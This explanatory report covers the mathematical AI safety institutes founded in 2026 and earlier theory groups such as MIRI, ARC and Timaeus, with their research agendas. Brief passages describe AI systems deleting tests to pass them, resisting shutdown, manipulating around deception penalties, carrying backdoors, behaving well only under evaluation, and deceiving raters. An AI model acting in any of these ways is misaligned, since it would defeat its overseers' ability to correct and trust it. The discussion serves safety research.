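# Mathematical AI safety institutes: how they are organised, and how their research differs from that of AI companies' safety teams

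## What a mathematical AI safety institute is

A mathematical AI safety institute is a research organisation that tries to make advanced AI safe mainly through mathematics and theoretical computer science. It is separate from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its researchers write definitions, look for proofs, including proofs that something cannot be done, and develop theories of how neural networks learn. Neural networks, which underlie almost all current AI, are large arrays of numbers adjusted automatically during training on data.

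Three such institutes appeared within a four-month period in 2026. Resolution, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, California, combined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute with Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies the mathematics of learning. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch on 15 June. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher who left OpenAI to do it. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), whose scientific director is the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, went public in the week of 8 September and plans its first full research semester for January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

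Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, heads Resolution, which was first called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, he announced the new name in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, saying that a startup founded a month earlier was already called Sequent.

### Five terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, an aligned assistant fixes the program, while a misaligned one may delete the test. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* uses a slightly broader definition, which also requires the system to avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight.

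A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The board game Go is a narrow example of what that would be like. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in physics, law, military planning and AI research too.

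A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one. A lab safety team is a group of researchers at a frontier lab who study or reduce the risks of its models. One example is OpenAI's Safety Systems team, which Kalai left.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided, often with help from other AI systems. For example, if a model produces a 300-page proof that nobody has time to read, a method called debate has a second model attack the proof and the first defend it. A human judge then rules only on the step where the two finally disagree.

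### Testing a system and reasoning about it

One way to check whether a system is safe is to test it. Suppose a developer puts 10,000 difficult requests to a model and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5 per cent once p passes roughly 0.0003. The developer can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000. But if the model goes on sale and receives a hundred million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 30,000 failures daily.

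Even this modest bound holds only if later requests resemble the test requests. Resolution identifies this condition as the source of alignment's difficulty. Researchers can observe good behaviour in training and in evaluations that they set up themselves, but they need a reason to expect the same behaviour on long tasks in the world, where they control much less. RESI's founders accept that testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) are crucial for finding faults, but they object that these methods "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent".

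The other way is to reason from stated assumptions, and RESI uses encryption as its example. For centuries people designed ciphers, watched others break them, and patched them, and the best argument for a cipher at any stage was that nobody had broken it yet. A cipher that swaps each letter for another can be broken using letter frequencies, since the most common symbol in a long English text probably stands for E. Designers responded by rotating among several alphabets, which flattened the frequencies. Nineteenth-century codebreakers then found that they could use repeated fragments of text to work out how often the rotation repeated.

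Modern cryptography started instead with a definition. In the early 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it should mean for an encryption scheme to hide a message, and one standard version of their idea is a game. An attacker picks two messages of equal length. A coin toss decides which one the scheme encrypts, and the attacker sees the encrypted message and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power guesses right with probability at most 1/2 + ε(k), where k is the length of the secret key and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k.

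A definition of this kind makes proof possible. The cryptographer shows that any attacker who wins the game noticeably more than half the time could be used to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible, such as one related to factoring large numbers. If the problem really is infeasible, no such attacker exists. This conclusion covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, which testing cannot do.

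The proof has limits. It doesn't cover a thief who works out the key from a chip's electricity consumption, because the definition of security doesn't include that kind of attack. A large quantum computer would also make factoring easy, so the assumption behind many older schemes would no longer hold. But cryptographers know which assumption each scheme depends on, so they know which developments to watch for and which schemes to replace if an assumption fails. RESI's founders point out that the main inventions of this period have survived decades of attack and an enormous growth in computing power.

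It is unclear how far the example of cryptography applies to AI. A cipher is a short procedure that its designer wrote down, whereas a neural network is produced by training. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the task is to look at a "pile of numbers" and try to extract what the system has learned. "Safe" is also a much vaguer word than "secret". RESI replies that secrecy seemed just as vague before someone defined it, and that cryptography advanced more by asking what any scheme could or could not achieve than by studying the ciphers of the day. Resolution's founders are more cautious about how much proof can achieve. They expect to prove guarantees only about training procedures under simplifying assumptions, not about neural networks themselves.

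The founders all want a priori confidence, meaning justified confidence, before anyone trains or releases a system, that it will behave safely. The idea predates them. The British research funding agency ARIA, in its *Mathematics for Safe AI* programme, had already proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs about how an AI system would act in it.

### Three conditions and the cases that strain them

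In this report, a mathematical AI safety institute is an organisation outside the frontier labs whose purpose is AI safety and whose main method is mathematics or theoretical computer science. The definition says "main" because none of the new institutes does only theory. Resolution describes its programme as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, and RESI wants to test its constructions in real systems and bring in economists and lawyers. Resolution is the most borderline of the three, but it qualifies because its founders choose experiments largely for their bearing on theory and give the lack of any large theory organisation in alignment as a reason for its existence.

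A theory group inside a company meets the conditions on purpose and method but not the one on location. The argument for excluding it is that an employer can move its researchers to more urgent work or keep an unwelcome result quiet, although a theorem is equally true whoever pays for it. Resolution's founders considered joining a lab and decided against it partly for such reasons. Labs also see some value in outside work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research and wrote of supporting conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier labs.

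One person can have ties to both an institute and a company, as Jacob Tsimerman does. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026. That month Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reported that he was joining OpenAI and that he considered a machine learning lab the best place to work on AI safety. MAISI launched less than six weeks later, with Tsimerman as scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, mentions both the directorship and his leave from Toronto to do safety work at OpenAI. MAISI meets the definition of an institute because it has no parent company or university. However, its scientific director's connection to a frontier lab bears on how independent it is, and a yes-or-no definition cannot capture degrees of independence.

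Government institutes fall outside the definition because of their methods. The AI Security Institute, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has safety as its purpose and is independent of the labs, but most of its work is measurement. Its staff have run large experiments on how AI systems persuade people. They have also compared the hacking abilities of freely downloadable models with those of the leading closed models, and found that the best downloadable ones were four to seven months behind. The institute also had an alignment team with a strong interest in theory, which would have come close to qualifying if the definition applied to teams. Part of that team went on to found Resolution.

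METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, does not qualify, for the same reason. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, METR began as the evaluation work of the Alignment Research Center, which also did theoretical research on alignment, and then split off. The people doing the two kinds of work shared the same worry about AI, but their methods differed enough that they ended up in separate organisations.

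The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University uses AI to improve mathematics. Its name is the one most likely to mislead, but it is not a mathematical AI safety institute, because its purpose is not to make AI safe. Carnegie Mellon University's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI* describes its aim as helping mathematicians use AI and formal methods, in which a computer checks reasoning step by step, to make mathematical work faster and more reliable. ICARM is a three-year pilot directed by Jeremy Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy, and is independent of the AI labs. The US National Science Foundation funds it as one of six mathematics institutes across the country, with additional money from the Simons Foundation. It also plans summer schools, workshops and a conference.

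Daily work at Resolution and ICARM can look almost identical. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how a researcher at Resolution spent about a week directing AI agents as they translated the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem of geometry, into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. A mathematician at ICARM might have spent the week the same way. Resolution did it because the theorem underlies singular learning theory, which connects the geometry of a model's errors with what the model learns, and its researchers hope to use that theory for alignment. Better tools from ICARM could well end up in safety research too, since engineers already use formal methods to make sure that software performs correctly.

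Some organisations only partly fit the definition. The Fields Institute's *Introducing the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI* gives the Toronto centre two equally important questions: how mathematics can make AI safer and more transparent, and how AI can help mathematicians make discoveries. The centre therefore half fits the definition. LawZero (2025), the Montréal nonprofit of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, shares RESI's slogan of AI that is "safe by design" and works outside the frontier labs, but its team is building AI systems of its own. LawZero's description of its work does not place it with the three institutes, though it would belong with them if theory turned out to be the larger part of that work.

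### Why three in four months

Most of the founders see the problem as urgent. Resolution's founders think that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, that alignment may not be ready by then, and that the labs' methods, which they call "essentially reactive", are unlikely to provide a priori confidence. RESI's founders say there is limited time to influence the basic design of such systems, because safety will be harder to add once AI is embedded in medicine, finance and defence. Tsimerman had followed the field with growing concern for a decade, and in 2025 he co-authored a paper on how AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. He has said he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before MAISI opened.

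By the middle of 2026, AI systems had become useful to theorists, and small groups could hope to work at closer to the speed of the labs. This explains the date better than urgency does, because the same fear was already widespread, and in 2025 Bensinger and colleagues had called instead for an aggressive policy response. Resolution's founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and the use of AI to refute a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Tsimerman told reporters he was impressed by a geometry result that an OpenAI model produced in May, on a problem he had tried to solve himself. RESI intends to use AI agents from the start to propose ideas and to write and check proofs.

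Money had also become easier to find. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that only six weeks passed between the founders' first conversation with Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and the confirmed grant, and that the founders expect more donors to follow. Coefficient Giving also provided MAISI's initial funding, so two of the three organisations share a funder. The groups may also have been in contact with each other, since at its launch Resolution was already talking to other organisations in alignment theory, some of them still unannounced.

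None of the founders attributes the timing to a discovery about safety. Tsimerman (2026) argues in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics can lead to precise and rigorous understanding, and he has said elsewhere that the right ideas for a safe superintelligence do not exist yet. Resolution's founders wrote in their launch announcement that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to work.

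## Earlier organisations: MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and Timaeus

Three small nonprofits did mathematical work on AI safety before the institutes of 2026 appeared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to define what good reasoning would mean for a machine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), based in Berkeley, tries to work out what a neural network will do from the numbers inside it. Timaeus studied how a network's loss landscape, meaning how its error varies with its parameters, affects what it learns. Several of Timaeus's leaders and researchers have since joined Resolution.

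### MIRI's agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It spent several years building a community around the subject before making technical research its main work in 2013.

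*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) laid out the programme. It cited an experiment in which two researchers set a search program to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. If a simple search can surprise its designers like this, testing a superintelligence is not enough to establish that it will behave the same way elsewhere, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of why it would.

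MIRI wanted a description of an intelligent agent acting in the world before anyone built one, and its model was Claude Shannon's description of perfect chess play. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. The tree is far too large for any computer to build, but from then on programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

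Most of the agenda is about designing reliable agents, which reason well and do as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. One puzzle is how such an agent should choose when another system can predict its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose a program plays this game against an exact copy of itself. If it uses standard causal reasoning, it treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays. But the copy will make the same move, so the program would do better to cooperate. It is hard to turn this into a general rule, because the other program might use the same method in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

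Self-improvement raises a different problem. A program that rewrites itself should check that the new version is safe, and the most rigorous check is a proof. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program that relies on proofs therefore cannot fully verify a successor that reasons by the same rules.

The agenda also calls for error tolerance, since early systems will contain mistakes. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. The toy version of this problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to press the button itself or to prevent people from pressing it. Penalties for deception do not help much, because they give the agent a reason to find forms of manipulation that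 the technical definition of deception misses.

The remaining part, value specification, means giving the system a good goal. Soares and Fallenstein expected that an agent would have to learn what people value, because nobody can write it down. They used a much simpler goal, the amount of diamond in the world, to show a related difficulty. A programmer can define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model of physics, in which atoms are no longer the basic objects, it has to work out what the old definition refers to in the new model.

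They chose these problems partly because they thought it unsafe to leave them to AI systems. An AI with reasons to deceive its programmers is a poor choice for designing the part of the system meant to remove those reasons. The same objection applies to Resolution and RESI, which both plan to use AI agents in their research.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly say there is about a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, every statement implies every true one, so if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory describes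 someone who has already finished every possible calculation, but real agents have to predict what a piece of software will do, or what will follow from a plan, without having done so.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this ideal with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process keeps producing theorems as trading goes on. Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 1" at 60 cents. A trader who notices that the two cannot both be true sells one share of each for a total of $1.30, owes at most $1 later, and keeps at least 30 cents. If the reasoner keeps making such mistakes, the trader can repeat this indefinitely.

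*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. "Efficiently computable" means, roughly, that the time the trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The main theorem is that, for any process that produces the theorems, some computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor. The algorithm that computes it pools a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and every day searches for prices at which the pool can make almost nothing, whichever mathematical statements turn out to be true.

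Several properties follow from this condition. A logical inductor eventually assigns a probability close to 10 per cent to the nth digit of π being a 7, provided that no quick method predicts the digit. If a program only ever outputs numbers in a certain range, the inductor learns this, often long before it could check the individual cases. It also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference, and in the limit its beliefs obey the ordinary laws of probability.

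The logical induction result pairs a definition with a proof, as the founding work of modern cryptography did, but cryptographers also had schemes that people could run. The logical induction algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose between actions, and there are only poor bounds on how long its guarantees take to hold. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

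### From secrecy to advocacy

In 2017 MIRI's leaders started a more ambitious project, whose technical details they kept to themselves. Almost all modern AI depends on gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. MIRI went looking for a different foundation, one that people could understand and align from the start.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that MIRI would from then on keep most results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them. He thought it plausible that a real understanding of alignment would also help people build dangerous AI sooner, and he contrasted two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number, makes calculations more trustworthy without speeding anything up, so its inventor could publish without worrying.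 Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but researchers relied on it to develop the neural networks that can. It is very hard to know beforehand which kind of insight one has found. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in private, because in public they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked.

He expected substantial drawbacks, as MIRI would find it harder to hire, get outside criticism and show donors that the work deserved support. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said it was useful that someone had taken this step, since others could learn from the consequences.

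Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. Outsiders are even less able to tell, because they have not seen the work. If MIRI had published it, later theorists could at least have learned what to avoid.

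According to Bourgon, MIRI turned to policy in 2023 because it had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because OpenAI's GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AI had general abilities comparable to people's. Politicians and the public had also taken the warnings more seriously than MIRI expected, which made an international agreement to halt the AI race look a little less unlikely. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that theory could support regulation.

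MIRI (2024) then announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work could yield significant results soon enough. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of alignment research. It had spent much of that year on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and had also drafted an international agreement. Donors have continued to support MIRI since the change. MIRI (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the 2025 fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

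### ARC and heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and before that on the problem that logical induction addresses. Garrabrant and colleagues cite his 2014 proposal for handling probabilities when nobody has yet proved how two mathematical statements are related. ARC applied the same question to a neural network rather than to mathematics as a whole. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

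ARC's evaluation team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023. The team left ARC at the end of that year to become METR.

ARC's theoretical work centres on heuristic arguments, which are formal estimates that new information can overturn. Mathematicians often use informal versions. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π contain a hundred 7s in a row, but most mathematicians are confident that they do, because the digits look random and an endless random sequence would contain such a run. They would reconsider if someone discovered a hidden rule in the digits. ARC has taken up a question from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers about why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements, and it would like to turn this way of reasoning into an algorithm.

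Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists the computational no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that ARC's Eric Neyman has written about, among this programme's main outputs. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits. Exactly 2^(2n) possible inputs end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles at random, each of these has a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so there should be about 2^n such cases. A circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence. According to the conjecture, every circuit with none has a fairly short explanation that a computer can check quickly, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no explanation would pass the check. If this is right, and if something similar holds for neural networks, then whenever a network never misbehaves although chance suggests it should, there is an explanation short enough to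 verify.

### Estimating rare outputs

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a billion random inputs has only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. To measure the rate to within about 10 per cent, the tester would need to see it roughly a hundred times, which would take about a hundred billion inputs.

ARC wants to deduce the rate from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the bad output occurs only when three internal signals are on together, and each is on for one input in a thousand. A hundred thousand samples are enough to estimate how often each signal is on. Multiplying the three rates, which assumes the signals are independent, gives an estimate of one in a billion, even if the tester has never seen all three on together. If the weights show that the first signal always switches on the second, the estimate rises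 to one in a million. The argument is heuristic and not a proof, because the estimate depends on what has been found in the network so far.

ARC's researchers tested such methods on small language models against naive sampling, which runs the model on random inputs and counts how often the rare output appears. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the model's internals did better. One group of these methods fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the extreme values that would produce the rare output. Importance sampling, which did better still, searches for inputs that lead to the output, draws them more often than chance would, and corrects the count afterwards. 4o4 AI's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* likewise reports that the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling but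 not red-teaming.

This result is mixed for ARC, because a safety team could reasonably conclude that it should just search. But in some cases searching cannot work even in principle. ARC has studied one of them, the backdoor, in which someone hides a trigger in a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, which may be as hard to guess as a password. ARC treats this as an analogy for a model that behaves well under evaluation and pursues a different goal afterwards.

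The researchers then returned to simpler networks. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman writes that ARC made faster progress that year than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, and he credits its decision to focus on outperforming random sampling. ARC's working belief, called the matching sampling principle, is that if a quantity can be estimated by running a network on random inputs, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

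A single artificial neuron shows why this is plausible. A common type passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling needs around 21,000 draws to get within about 1 per cent of that. In a network of many layers, an algorithm has to carry such calculations from each layer to the next. This is easiest in a wide network with random weights, where each neuron adds up many nearly independent signals, so the total again roughly follows a bell curve. Training disrupts this randomness, so for a trained network the algorithm also needs a description of what the network has learned.

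Results so far follow this order of difficulty. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of Neyman's post, reports preliminary progress towards matching sampling on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers. ARC has since found fairly general methods that compete with sampling whenever the quantity is an average of random products. It has also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. Shallow Review estimates that ARC has between one and ten full-time researchers. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director expects rapid growth and hopes to use the explanations to detect and address misalignment.

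*ARC's research agenda*, by a postdoctoral mathematician who discloses having been turned down for a training place with ARC, calls the mathematics solid but its bearing on safety unclear. The doubt is reasonable, because ARC's algorithm can estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic only if it has a formal test for "catastrophic" and an assumed distribution of inputs. Nobody has either for a model that millions of people use. In ordinary testing, too, the assumed inputs differ from the real ones, but an algorithm that works from the weights could at least repeat its calculation for many different assumptions.

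### Timaeus and the geometry of learning

Timaeus, founded in 2023, studied why training settles on one solution when many fit the data equally well. This matters for alignment because a model that does what its developers intend and one that only appears to do so can have the same training error. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, left a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct the research. His team relied on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed.

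The basic idea can be shown with a model that has one adjustable number, w. If the model's error is w², it is perfect at w = 0, and its error stays below 0.0001 as long as w is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range 0.02 wide. If the error is w⁴, the model is still perfect only at 0, but its error stays below 0.0001 for any w between −0.1 and 0.1, a range 0.2 wide. If one network contained both solutions, a learning process that wandered among its good settings would spend about ten times as long near the second, so learning favours the flatter solution.

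This advantage grows as the allowed error shrinks. If the error must stay below ε, the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4), so at ε = 0.00000001 the second is a hundred times the first. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients of the two solutions. With more parameters, volume replaces width. We can measure the volume of nearby settings whose error is within ε of the solution's. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is low, many nearby settings do almost as well, and specifying the solution takes less precision.

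In a textbook statistical model with d parameters, the error rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl, and λ is always d/2. This rule does not hold for neural networks, because the parameters in one layer multiply those in another. Suppose a model outputs a × b × x when the right answer is always zero. The model is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form two lines, and the point where they cross is a singularity. λ is 1/2 there, compared with the textbook value of 1 for two parameters. Watanabe proved that the exponent λ exists in such cases by using the resolution of singularities, the theorem that a Resolution researcher has been translating into Lean.

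His theory also describes a trade-off between accuracy and flatness. With n data points, each solution gets a score of roughly nL + λ ln n, where L is its average error, and an idealised learner ends up near the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a flat solution with λ = 1/4 has an average error 0.001 higher than a sharp one with λ = 1/2. The flat solution has the lower score as long as 0.001n is less than ¼ ln n, which holds up to about 1,900 data points. Beyond that, the learner switches to the sharper, more accurate solution. This would look like a sudden change in the model's behaviour, which alignment researchers would like to be able to predict.

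Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Researchers estimate it by starting from the trained weights, changing them at random while pulling them back towards low error, and recording how much the error rises on average. A small rise indicates a flat region and a low λ. Timaeus researchers tracked this estimate while training a language model with about three million parameters. The estimate changed in stages that corresponded to new abilities, as the model learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers have since estimated λ for language models with at least a billion parameters, though the largest models whose sizes are public are around a thousand times bigger. Resolution describes the Timaeus agenda as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory with practical applications at the billion-parameter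 scale.

Watanabe's learner is an idealisation, and gradient descent only partly resembles it. Resolution's founders also think the theory may show developers when to intervene in training but cannot show them what behaviour to aim for. If the simplest way for a model to score well is to deceive the people who rate its answers, a preference for flat solutions will favour deception.

### Influence on the frontier labs

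Resolution's founders wrote at their launch that no existing theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning, the training of large neural networks, works at frontier scale. They have an interest in saying so, because it supports their case for a large new organisation. But the claim also covers Timaeus, where several of them worked, and what MIRI and ARC report about themselves is consistent with it.

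Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, and that they were not supposed to. His goal was what he called deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For instance, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today can avoid their mistakes because later mathematicians developed better concepts. By this standard MIRI may have done well. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This is hard to verify, and influencing those discussions falls well short of changing how anyone trains a model. ARC's methods have so far worked on small language models and even simpler networks.

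Two apparent counterexamples do not quite refute the claim. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, is the main alignment technique in use today. Theorists including Christiano and Resolution's head, Geoffrey Irving, helped to develop it, but as employees of OpenAI and DeepMind. ARC's evaluation team did influence the labs from outside, but through measurement rather than theory. It tested models before release and advised Anthropic on its first policy for matching safeguards to a model's abilities.

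The claim therefore holds on the public record, although labs do not publish everything about how they train their models. Its implications for the new institutes are less clear. MIRI's largest project tried to replace gradient descent and failed. ARC, Timaeus and Resolution all study the networks that gradient descent produces, so MIRI's failure is weak evidence about their chances. Resolution's founders think small nonprofits have lacked the scale and engineering to apply theory to frontier models, and their $160 million grant lets them test that. More engineers will not help, however, if the methods stop working on large models for mathematical reasons.

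## How the institutes founded in 2026 organise their work

Resolution's founders think that earlier theory nonprofits were too small to affect frontier AI, so they are building a large one. RESI will bring together researchers from several disciplines, many of them visitors, in working groups. MAISI will gather university mathematicians for a semester.

### Resolution

Resolution is a permanent laboratory with salaried staff. At its launch it aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, whereas ARC has at most ten full-time researchers. Resolution opened its first hiring round two weeks after the launch, according to Irving. It may be growing faster than planned. A summary of a Resolution job advert on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* mentions more than 60 staff within six months, but this is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary. The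 largest group works in Berkeley, and others work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

The founders call the structure federated. A handful of research directors each run one area and have substantial freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. They all report to Geoffrey Irving. The founders want to keep what they think makes small alignment teams succeed, such as opinionated leaders and little time spent on coordination, while sharing engineers, security and fundraising.

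They named five research areas at the launch. Earlier organisations had already worked on three of them: scalable oversight, learning theory (which includes Timaeus's work) and heuristic arguments (ARC's subject). The fourth, game theory, covers MIRI's old field of agent foundations as well as mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result. The fifth is personas, which are groups of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour. Irving gave an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When researchers trained a model on code with unmarked security holes, it also began to express admiration for dictators.

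By the time of that interview, the list had changed. Irving named learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, had previously been part of scalable oversight. Philosophy was new, and heuristic arguments were no longer listed separately. The founders had said from the start that the final list would depend on which directors joined.

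Resolution's philosophy team is still developing its agenda, and early hires will help set its priorities, according to *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advert from September 2026. One possible project concerns words with several meanings, such as "honesty". An honest assistant might be one that never states a falsehood, or one that also volunteers unwelcome facts, and a developer has to know which meaning a model has learned. Another possible project is to work out what kinds of conceptual research people can safely hand over to AI. The head of the research area interviews applicants, and senior leaders may join at the final stage.

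Resolution will publish its results openly and quickly by default, after a dual-use review that checks whether they could also help someone do harm. MIRI's policy from 2018 was to keep its results private by default.

Frontier labs may not use the results that an institute publishes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to give labs comparisons between training methods, in which a proof or a small experiment shows that one method overcomes a particular obstacle and another does not. The lab would then have to try the better method on its own systems, large parts of which outsiders cannot see. Resolution plans no large training runs of its own. Irving would also count a convincing demonstration that alignment is hard as a success, because it could persuade labs or governments to change course.

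### One organisation or several

Resolution's founders pursue several approaches because they do not think any one of them is highly likely to work. This is a good reason for the field to try several approaches, but it does not show that one organisation should pursue them all. If five approaches each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, whether the teams work for one organisation or five.

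The founders' case for a single organisation depends on partial successes fitting together. Suppose two teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem and a further 30 per cent chance of solving half. If they never combine their results, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent. If they do combine them, and two halves always make a full solution, the chance rises by 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points, to 28 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real halves may not fit together, but Resolution gives several examples of how they might.

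In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. Game theorists might prove that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone. But training might never reach that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time at random, but two players who always choose whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move can cycle forever without reaching it. Learning theory could show which equilibria training reaches, and a proof about debate is of little use without that knowledge.

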